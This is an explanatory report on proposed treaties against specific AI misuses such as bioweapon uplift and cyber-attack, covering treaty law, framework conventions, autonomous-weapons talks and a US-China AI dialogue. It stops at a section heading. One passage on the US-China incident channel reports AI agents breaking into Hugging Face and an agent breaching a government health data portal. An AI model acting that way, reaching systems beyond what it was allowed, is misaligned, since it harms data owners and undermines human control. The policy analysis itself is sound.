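# Treaties against specific misuses of AI: cyber-attack and biological weapons

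## What a treaty on one misuse of AI is

A treaty against a specific misuse of AI is an agreement between states that covers only one harmful use of AI, such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. No such treaty is in force, but older treaties on biological weapons and computer crime already forbid the worst of these acts. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many new agreements on AI, most of them much broader.

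A stand-alone treaty regulates one isolated problem and sets up no process for further agreements. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study by Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, calls making such treaties the piecemeal approach. It contrasts this with the framework convention, a broad treaty that sets general duties, which later agreements called protocols make specific.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

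The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets the rules for other treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A "convention", a "protocol" and a "pact" can therefore have the same legal force.

States first adopt the treaty's text. At an international conference, this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adopting the text does not bind any state to it. Governments then sign the treaty. Where the text calls for ratification, signing shows only that a state is willing to continue the process, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

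Ratification is the act by which a state consents to the treaty, usually by lodging a document with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Governments use the time between signing and ratifying to win approval at home and to pass the laws that give the treaty domestic effect, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A state that never signed can still accede, with the same legal result, if the treaty allows it.

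A state's consent takes full effect only when the treaty enters into force. Most treaties set a condition for this, often a minimum number of ratifications. If a treaty sets none, every negotiating state must consent before it enters into force. Once the treaty is in force, a state that has consented is a state party. It must perform the treaty in good faith across its whole territory, and it cannot use its national law as an excuse for not doing so.

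A treaty can take years to come into effect. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, almost three years later, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. It now has 189 states parties and four signatories, and those four owe only the signatory's duty under it. The Vienna Convention took eleven years, from 1969 to 1980. At either pace, a treaty drafted with today's AI models in mind would take effect long after those models were out of date.

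### Why it does not bind a company or a criminal directly

A treaty depends on consent, which only states can give. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Large states can stay out, as India did when it declined to sign the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty. Villalobos and Maas attribute this partly to India's absence from the negotiations.

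These treaties bind companies and criminals only indirectly, through national law. Suppose that a company's chatbot helps a customer grow a dangerous pathogen for use as a weapon, in a country that belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither the company nor the customer has broken the convention, because neither is a party to it. But Article IV obliges the country to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the development and acquisition of biological weapons on its territory. If parliament has passed a law to do this, a prosecutor can charge the customer under it, and perhaps the company too, depending on how the law treats people who supply help. Without such a law, the country has failed in its treaty duty and other states can complain, but the customer may well go free.

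In some legal systems a ratified treaty becomes national law automatically, but even there, criminal courts generally need a statute that names the offence and the penalty. A treaty on AI misuse would need such statutes too, so its effect on a developer would depend on the laws and policing in the countries with jurisdiction over that developer.

### Four terms from the AI debate

Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's ability to cause a given harm from using an AI system, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Someone who repairs a dishwasher with a chatbot's guidance has gained only what the chatbot added to the manual and a few online videos, and the same comparison applies to someone who wants to make a toxin. A model's knowledge alone is a poor measure of uplift. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports researcher Luca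 Righetti's argument that a model able to answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a non-expert create a weapon. He prefers tests that would settle the question for policymakers, such as a hypothetical randomised controlled trial with non-experts.

A dual-use tool, such as a set of lock picks, can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. In computing, the two uses overlap almost completely. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert review, describes AI that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. Engineers who repair software have to find the same flaws.

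A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a speech or checking a spreadsheet. This complicates a treaty because there may be no separate "bioweapon AI" to ban. The system that could help someone make a biological weapon may be the same one that a biology student uses for homework.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so that anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter it. A student can download a small one to a laptop and keep using it offline. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, also defines the term by public availability for download, so drafters would at least not start from rival definitions. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, drawing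 on the same expert review, notes that misuse of these models in particular is harder to prevent and trace.

### Weapons, crimes and supplies

For AI misuse, the most useful way to classify treaties is by what they control. Lawyers classify treaties in many other ways, such as by the number of parties or by whether the text is complete in itself.

| Type | Whom it binds | What it controls | Existing example |
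|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament treaty | States, in their own conduct | What states possess and do: developing, making, stockpiling or using a weapon | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Suppression convention | States, which must then prosecute or extradite individuals | Crimes by individuals, such as hijacking an aircraft | 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking |
| Supply control | States, which must then supervise suppliers and exporters | Materials, tools and exports | UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) |

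Resolution 1540 is a decision of the UN Security Council, not a treaty. It requires all states to keep private groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It binds every UN member because members agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Such decisions are one of the few ways to bind a state to a new rule without its consent to that rule.

Actual treaties combine these functions. The Biological Weapons Convention is mainly a disarmament treaty, but Article III also forbids states parties to transfer biological weapons or help anyone acquire them, and Article IV requires the national prohibitions described above.

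A treaty on AI-assisted biological weapons could take several forms. States could promise not to use AI to design pathogens for their own arsenals. They could agree to make it a crime to knowingly give AI help to someone who wants a weapon. Or they could require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders, and AI developers to control access to models with certain abilities. The choice affects how much each state's performance depends on everyone else's. Villalobos and Maas distinguish law-making treaties, whose duties hold whether or not other parties carry them out, from interdependent treaties, in which one party's performance is conditional on the others'. A duty to prosecute people who build biological weapons fits the law-making pattern, since a state gains from it even if its neighbours are lax. A promise between rivals to refrain from cyber-attacks is in practice much closer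 to the interdependent kind.

### What existing law already covers

Several instruments apply to these harms now:

- The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of biological weapons in war.
- The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling them.
- Resolution 1540 requires every state to have laws and controls that keep such weapons from private groups.
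- The Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalise acts such as illegal access to computer systems.
- The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, extends that approach to a treaty open to all states.
- The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, which can include a cyber-attack with sufficiently destructive effects.

These rules apply regardless of the tool used. A poisoner commits the same offence whether they learned the method from a chatbot or a library book. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law does cover AI as such, but it does little for this problem. Villalobos and Maas point out that it makes exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and activities before deployment, and that it pays less attention to the risks of more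 advanced models.

A new treaty could plausibly add duties on the companies that build and release models, an agreed definition of forbidden help, and some way for states to learn whether others are complying. These measures would apply before anyone is hurt, whereas forbidding the attack a second time would add very little. There is a case for making such rules separately for biology. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an analysis by a British think tank, says there is a realistic possibility that rules on biological AI will develop apart from general AI regulation, because the subject needs special expertise and the Biological Weapons Convention already offers a base. It also warns that safeguards on the leading general models are unlikely to deal with open-source biological tools already in circulation. A treaty confined to the largest AI companies would have the same problem.

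States considering a new treaty also have an easier option, which is to agree on how an existing treaty applies to AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means is taken into account in interpreting it. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have reached a series of additional understandings this way at their review conferences, so they could in principle do the same for AI assistance without negotiating a new text.

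Compliance may be hard to check. Inspectors can count a declared stockpile, but a conversation with a chatbot may leave no record, or leave one only on a company's server or a private laptop. A request from a vaccine researcher may also look much like one from someone who intends harm.

### Limiting misuse or limiting development

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements on AI published since 2023 and found that most would apply to the development of any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. The suggested limits range from 10^21 to 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. These limits would apply regardless of what the developer or its customers intend to do with the model.

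Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full draft of this kind in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and their draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under Article I, states parties would not develop it and would "prohibit and prevent" its development in their jurisdictions. Because nobody knows at what point AI becomes that capable, the draft sets the limits low:

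- new training runs above 10^24 FLOP are forbidden;
- runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring;
- any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of AI processor, has to sit in a monitored facility (16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025);
- some research on better AI methods is off limits as well.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use, which is four times the draft treaty's ceiling. The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. Its main aim is to prevent AI from escaping human control, and less misuse would be a welcome side effect.

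The two approaches apply to different people. A firm that trains a very large new chatbot for schools would violate the draft agreement's limits but no rule against misuse. A criminal who writes malicious software with an existing open-weight model would be guilty under an ordinary cybercrime law, but the draft contains little to stop him because it aims to preserve the use of current AI. Scholefield and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunction. If a treaty's offence requires a human being with a harmful aim, it would probably not cover an AI agent that broke into a network when nobody wanted it to.

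The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, an older agreement within a wider convention on conventional weapons, is an example of a narrow prohibition. It forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone, but does not restrict the lasers used in surgery or supermarket checkouts. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for banning a technology early, but find it too weak for their purpose because its wording does not stop anyone from testing such a device or making one by accident. That weakness matters much less for a treaty on misuse, which aims to leave the general technology in use.

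The narrower approach is harder to verify. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which is why Scher and colleagues think states could verify a halt. They concede that controls would have to be more invasive at the later stage when someone runs a finished model, which is when misuse happens. A treaty on misuse would need other evidence, such as records of DNA orders or tests of a model before its release. Developers would have to run those tests, so the treaty would not completely separate misuse from development, but the duty would depend on the harm a model can help with rather than the amount of computation used to train it.

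## Separate treaties or one framework, and which states must join

States that want rules on AI misuse can write a separate treaty for each harm, or agree on a broad treaty first and add the details later. They also have to choose a forum for the talks and decide which states must join. These decisions affect each other. Many states can join a broad treaty because it requires little of them at first, but a precise treaty would achieve little without the states that have the most capable AI.

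### The case for separate treaties

Negotiators dealing with a single harm can specify who must do what, by when, and who checks. Villalobos and Maas prefer a broad treaty, but they concede that treaties on single global risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, generally have more specific and robust means of implementation than framework conventions. They cite the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and material accounting. The Biological Weapons Convention is just as narrow but has no inspectors, so a narrow subject makes strong checks possible but doesn't guarantee them.

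*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an essay in a University of California, Davis law journal, makes a theoretical case for the same choice. It draws on rational institutional design, a theory that states shape their institutions to fit the problem they face. In a coordination problem, such as allocating radio frequencies, every state gains from a common rule and has little reason to break it. In a cooperation problem, such as an arms race, each state would like the others to hold back while it carries on, so a treaty needs a way to detect violations. A treaty on AI as a whole would have to handle both kinds of problem.

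The essay therefore recommends targeted regimes for specific problems, partly because a narrow subject leaves countries less to bargain over. In a broad negotiation, a government can block a rule on dangerous pathogens until it gets what it wants on chip exports. The essay's example is armed conflict, particularly autonomous weapons, which it describes as ready for international regulation. Six months after the essay appeared, states tried to regulate these weapons in Geneva, but the result disappointed those who wanted binding rules.

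Separate treaties also limit the damage when talks fail. If negotiations on cyber-attack collapse, a finished agreement on biological weapons still stands.

### The case for a framework

A framework convention's general duties, such as a duty to "take measures" or develop policies, bind states even though they are vague. The convention also sets objectives for what follows and creates bodies to continue the process, usually a conference of the parties, where member states meet and make decisions, and an administrative secretariat.

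Vague duties let rivals join the same treaty before they agree on details. Villalobos and Maas fear that AI law could otherwise split between two treaties. The United States and its allies might conclude one on model safety, with obligations light enough to preserve their technical lead. A group of countries from the Global South, possibly led by China, might respond with another that demands benefit-sharing and strict measures against risk. A framework could include general commitments on both subjects and leave the specifics to protocols. Its standing conference would also make it harder for states to choose new negotiating partners for every issue, so each member would have a seat in later talks.

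Another argument for a framework is that states may not yet know enough to write specific rules. The Collingridge dilemma is that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is new, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology is hard to control. Villalobos and Maas conclude that it may be better to leave specific rules to protocols, which states can write when they know more. Multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so a precise one could lock in its mistakes for decades.

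Framework treaties have drawbacks familiar from environmental law. Some governments treat the general duties as the most they need to do, or ratify the framework and then refuse its protocols. A framework can also make a problem look fully regulated, which crowds out better solutions. The international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, argues that if states need a framework, they are probably already deadlocked, so negotiations on any protocol with enforceable duties will be long and difficult too. Her argument is persuasive where governments know what they want and disagree about it, but weaker where they are still unsure how dangerous a technology is, because better evidence could change their positions.

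Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, try to shorten the wait by proposing a framework and a first protocol together. The protocol, on public safety and security, would sort AI into four tiers:

- low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated regulation;
- developers of higher-risk AI would need licences based on common safety standards;
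- only a joint international laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI;
- nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues are concerned with AI-assisted pathogens and cyberweapons, and with AI that escapes human control. A single protocol would cover all of these because it classifies systems by how dangerous they are, whatever the type of harm. It might also need a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a way to settle disputes. That is a lot to ask of a first protocol, and countries with leading AI companies would have to hand over their most advanced work to the joint laboratory.

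### How long protocols take

Villalobos and Maas compared the dates on which three framework conventions entered into force with the dates for later agreements under them.

| Framework convention and year in force | Later agreement and year in force | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention, 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, 2005 | 11 years |
| UN climate convention, 1994 | Paris Agreement, 2016 | 22 years |
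| Convention on Biological Diversity, 1993 | Cartagena Protocol, 2003 | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity, 1993 | Nagoya Protocol, 2014 | 21 years |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1988 | Montreal Protocol, 1989 | Under four months |

The two longest gaps are somewhat misleading because neither measures how long a framework takes to produce its first detailed rules. Paris was the climate convention's second major agreement, and Nagoya covers the sharing of benefits from genetic resources, while Cartagena covers modified organisms. The gaps before the first detailed rules were a few months, 10 years and 11 years.

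Kyoto's delay also had a specific cause, the rule on which states had to ratify before it took effect. States adopted the protocol in December 1997, less than four years after the climate convention took effect, but ratification took another seven years. At least 55 states had to ratify, including enough industrialised states to account for 55% of all industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004.

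The Montreal Protocol's gap is so short partly because its parent convention was slow to take effect. States concluded the ozone convention in March 1985 and finished the protocol in September 1987, a year before the convention took effect. The protocol's rules took effect nearly four years after the convention was first signed. This was still far quicker than the climate and biodiversity agreements, most likely because the original protocol controlled eight listed chemicals, which a fairly small industry produced. That narrow scope made it close to a stand-alone treaty in content.

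These five agreements suggest that a narrow subject and a manageable entry condition matter more for speed than the legal form. But five agreements are too few to show which form is faster, especially without a matching sample of stand-alone treaties.

### A framework with some detailed rules

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention that also sets detailed duties where states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has this design. It regulated the transport of waste in detail from the start but left liability for damage to a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, ten years after the convention, and 25 years later it still lacked the ratifications to take effect. The example supports putting as much as possible into the original treaty.

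For AI, the first text would ban some things outright, such as highly advanced systems that people could misuse very easily and widely. It would ideally include a full system for checking compliance, or at least a basic one that the conference of the parties could strengthen without a new protocol. Members would also have to negotiate a list of further protocols, perhaps within set periods. States that complied would get economic advantages, such as access to other members' markets. Villalobos and Maas support these incentives by citing a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to achieve their intended effects but that economic incentives helped.

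The duty to negotiate is probably the weakest part. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its members to pursue negotiations on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, but they have not concluded one. Market access is a stronger inducement, but it works only if large economies are willing to exclude each other's products.

A hybrid would probably cover biological weapons in its main text, since almost every state already rejects them, and leave cyber-attack to a protocol. It would differ from a stand-alone biological treaty mainly in its arrangements for later agreements. Those arrangements have a drawback, because a government that objects to the wider package, perhaps over its rules on benefit-sharing, may stay out of the biological rules as well.

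### One model, several harms

Separate treaties fit badly with general-purpose models, because each treaty would apply to the same systems. If states had one treaty on biological weapons and another on cyber-attack, each with its own inspectors, both teams would have to examine the same model at the same company, probably in the same few weeks before its release. If the cyber inspectors then demanded retraining, the biological inspectors might have to start again, because retraining can change a model's other abilities. Villalobos and Maas also worry that separate regimes would fragment the law on a general-purpose technology with a concentrated development chain.

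Defenders of separate treaties can reply that the model is only one step towards either harm, and that the other steps have little in common. Someone who wants a biological weapon also needs biological material, laboratory equipment, practical skill and a way to spread the agent. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) calls such weapons easy to make but unpredictable and difficult to deploy, and thinks that AI does not change this. States can place duties on the suppliers of some of these materials, but supply controls also have limits. Lewis recalls that earlier efforts considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

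An attacker who breaks into a computer network needs little more than a computer and a connection, so there is no comparable supplier to supervise. The politics also differ. Almost all states have legally renounced biological weapons, and a strict treaty against them would barely restrict their armed forces. Many of the same states run cyber operations, so a strict cyber treaty would restrict their own agencies.

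The objection therefore applies to model testing and much less to the rest of a treaty. States could meet it by giving several treaties a common testing body, as they have done with nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and under regional agreements such as the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean. An AI testing body would need technical methods that inspectors can rely on. It would also have less authority over a company whose government had joined only one of the treaties.

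### Small groups and universal talks

A few like-minded states can usually agree on a treaty sooner than the whole United Nations. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of states adopt their safety protocol first, but they want it eventually to apply to every country, so that none can impose unacceptable risks on the others. States that join late are a serious problem for a treaty against misuse, because a criminal needs a capable model from only one country.

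The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how hard it is to expand a small group. Villalobos and Maas class it as plurilateral, meaning that states outside a certain group can join only if the existing parties unanimously agree. They expect many states to stay out because those states had little part in the negotiations. The Budapest Convention had the same problem with Brazil as with India. Brazil did not join until 2022, two decades after states concluded the convention.

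This convention would not become a treaty on misuse even if more states joined. It exempts national defence and national security, which cover much of what governments might do with AI in weapons programmes or cyber operations. It also exempts activities before deployment, when a developer could test a model for dangerous abilities and fix what it finds. Villalobos and Maas also consider most of its obligations redundant, because well-established international rules already contain them.

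### Voting rules and the 44-state problem

Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds majority, over the objections of a minority. Many disarmament forums work by consensus instead, so one state can block a decision. Powerful states are more willing to take part when nobody can outvote them, and a text they accept is more likely to change what they do. Under majority voting, opponents of a text lose the vote and then decline to ratify it.

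The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that a single state may still be able to block a treaty after a majority vote has adopted it. In 1996 India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But under Article XIV, the treaty can enter into force only after ratification by 44 named states, which took part in the conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors. The negotiators reasoned that a test ban would mean little without the states able to build a bomb.

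The rule lets any of the 44 states block the treaty's entry into force. By 2025, nine ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed; and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty is still not in force. It has still had some effect, because states built most of its monitoring network, which has detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

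Drafters of a treaty on AI misuse would face the same choice. If they required ratification by named countries with the leading AI developers, any one of those countries could stop the treaty from taking effect. If they required only a number of ratifications, say 30, the treaty could take effect quickly but without any country that trains advanced models. As a compromise, the Montreal Protocol required 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly use a share of the world's AI computing capacity, or of the market for synthetic DNA. Even this condition can give one state a veto if the shares are very unequal, as happened with Russia under the Kyoto Protocol.

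The rule for when a treaty takes effect should reflect how much each state's compliance depends on the others'. A treaty that only obliges states to prosecute offenders could sensibly take effect once any 30 states have joined. For a mutual promise to refrain from cyber-attacks, it makes more sense to require specific states to join first, despite the risk that the treaty never takes effect.

### How the autonomous weapons talks ended

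In November 2026 states tried to agree on rules for one harmful use of AI, autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every party has a veto. The convention is a 1980 framework with five protocols, each on a specific category of weapons. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. They do not have to use AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

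In September, a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide its legal nature (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days a year and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

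On 29 October, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The weapons convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states had no vote in Geneva.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The talks ran through Friday night and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that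 Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, confirmed to reporters that some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

The change matters because the new mandate does not commit anyone to a treaty. A group of government experts will develop the instrument and recommend what legal force, if any, it should have. For it to become a binding protocol, a later meeting of the parties would have to adopt it, again by consensus, and governments would then have to ratify it. Any state that disliked the word "negotiate" will therefore have more chances to block binding rules.

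Accounts differ somewhat on which states wanted binding rules. Mother Jones counted nearly 100 countries in favour of quick, binding rules and named the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, puts the supporters at more than 100 and lists European and NATO states, China and Iran as favourable or open to a new protocol. However, it also includes Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats in the same account accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the American delegates sought a compromise, although Washington was reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

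Reactions split along similar lines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, complained that states had agreed merely to talk for a 14th year.

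The outcome weakens the claim in *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* that this subject was ripe, because a narrow topic and a large majority did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty. But it is poor evidence against narrow treaties in general, because opponents had a veto in this forum that they would not have had in a different one. The outcome is also a problem for supporters of frameworks, since the convention already had the standing meetings and protocol procedure that they recommend.

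The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any member can block a new agreement. According to Antena 3, it has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, which is roughly right, since its most recent protocol, from 2003, mainly concerns explosives left behind after a war. States can negotiate elsewhere, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. That ban bound the states that joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. An AI misuse treaty made this way might be clear and strict but leave out the countries whose models matter most. Talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention have stalled and also depend on consensus, so moving the subject there would not remove the veto.

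### Lewis's conditions and the US-China dialogue

Lewis published his article in August 2026, after American researchers had used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. He regards calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality", and sets out what one would require:

1. The parties share a perception of the risk. Lewis's model is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which led to a generation of arms agreements because leaders on both sides feared nuclear war.
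2. All of them agree that they need to address it. He thought that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States.
3. They accept limits on who takes part. Each additional participant makes agreement harder, so he would avoid starting at the United Nations and would not seat companies as equals of states.

Lewis adds that an agreement without China would have limited value, but warns that China might negotiate to slow the United States down. He says that in conventional arms talks, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. The same could happen with AI if a treaty applied only to the most capable models while one country had most of them.

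In late September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to hold talks on AI, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two countries had held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in November 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The September agreement added a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

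In a speech before the next Trump-Xi meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be directly useful to a treaty on misuse. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the US-China channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

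Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. It covers the two armed forces' conduct, not criminals' use of AI. Press accounts of the meeting describe no formal session of the dialogue and no working incident channel.

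By late November the dialogue had easily met Lewis's third condition, since it has only two participants. The first condition seems partly met for cyber incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely reason for an alert. Governments have no comparable biological incident to cite.

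The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a commentary published on the day of the September meeting, was more hopeful than Lewis. It urged the two presidents to begin work on AI and biological weapons immediately if the AI companies' reports were correct. The terms that InfoCom describes contain no specific commitment on the subject. There is some precedent for acting before a disaster, since states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. However, the major powers gave up little by accepting that ban, and limits on general-purpose AI could require them to give up much more.

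The evidence on the second condition is mixed. China's agreement to talk is more than Lewis expected, but neither side has accepted a limit on its models. Bessent said competition had nothing to do with the military understanding. Yet in the week of the Shenzhen meeting his government tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, and Trump used the summit to declare his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

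Triolo is more practical about what the incident channel needs. Each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would also need technical staff, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutes. Either country could pass its reporting law without waiting for the other. A treaty on AI-driven cyber-attack would need much the same information as the channel.

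## How to define the forbidden act

Governments that agree to negotiate still have to describe what they want to forbid. This is harder for a dual-use technology such as AI than for landmines, which have few peaceful uses.

### The five parts of a prohibition

A prohibition can have five parts: the actor, the conduct, the object, the purpose and the threshold. In a rule that no visitor may catch trout under 25 centimetres for sale, the visitor is the actor, catching is the conduct, trout are the object, sale is the purpose and 25 centimetres is the threshold. Without the purpose, the rule would also apply to visitors fishing for their own supper.

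Two existing treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the UN Convention against Cybercrime, define the parts of the forbidden act differently. The final text of the cybercrime convention appears in the European Commission's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

| Part | Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | UN Convention against Cybercrime, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
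| Actor | Each state party | Any person, through national criminal law |
| Conduct | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining | Obtaining, producing, selling, importing, distributing or possessing |
| Object | Biological agents, toxins and the means of delivering them | Hacking tools, passwords and similar data |
| Purpose | Any purpose that is not peaceful | Committing a computer crime |
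| Threshold | Types and quantities beyond peaceful needs | Tools made "primarily" for crime |

The choice of whose acts to forbid has the largest effect on what a treaty covers. If states only make promises about their own conduct, the treaty does not make anything a crime for private individuals. A treaty that only criminalises acts by private individuals does not cover a government's weapons programme.

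Treaties usually describe conduct with some mix of five verbs: develop, possess, transfer, assist and use. For an AI model, developing would mean training it, and possessing would mean holding a copy of its parameters. "Transfer" is less clear, because a company that sells access over the internet keeps the parameters on its own servers, and a court might decide that it has transferred nothing. Drafters who want to cover such a company should write "give access to".

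"Assist" is the broadest verb. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what it prohibits (text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty). Those words could easily cover help from a chatbot, but they could just as easily cover a university's chemistry course unless the rule also requires a harmful purpose.

An AI rule could target the weapon that results, the answer a model gives or the model itself. Existing law already covers the weapon. A ban on certain answers could make it illegal for a model to produce a paragraph that is legal in a library book. A ban on the model would also apply to everyone who uses it for something else.

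A treaty's threshold is sometimes a single adjective. Under the Budapest Convention, hindering a computer system is a crime only if the hindering is "serious", and the Council of Europe's explanatory report lets each state decide what that means. A state may, for example, require a minimum amount of damage. The same attack can therefore be a crime in one member state but not in another.

### The purpose test

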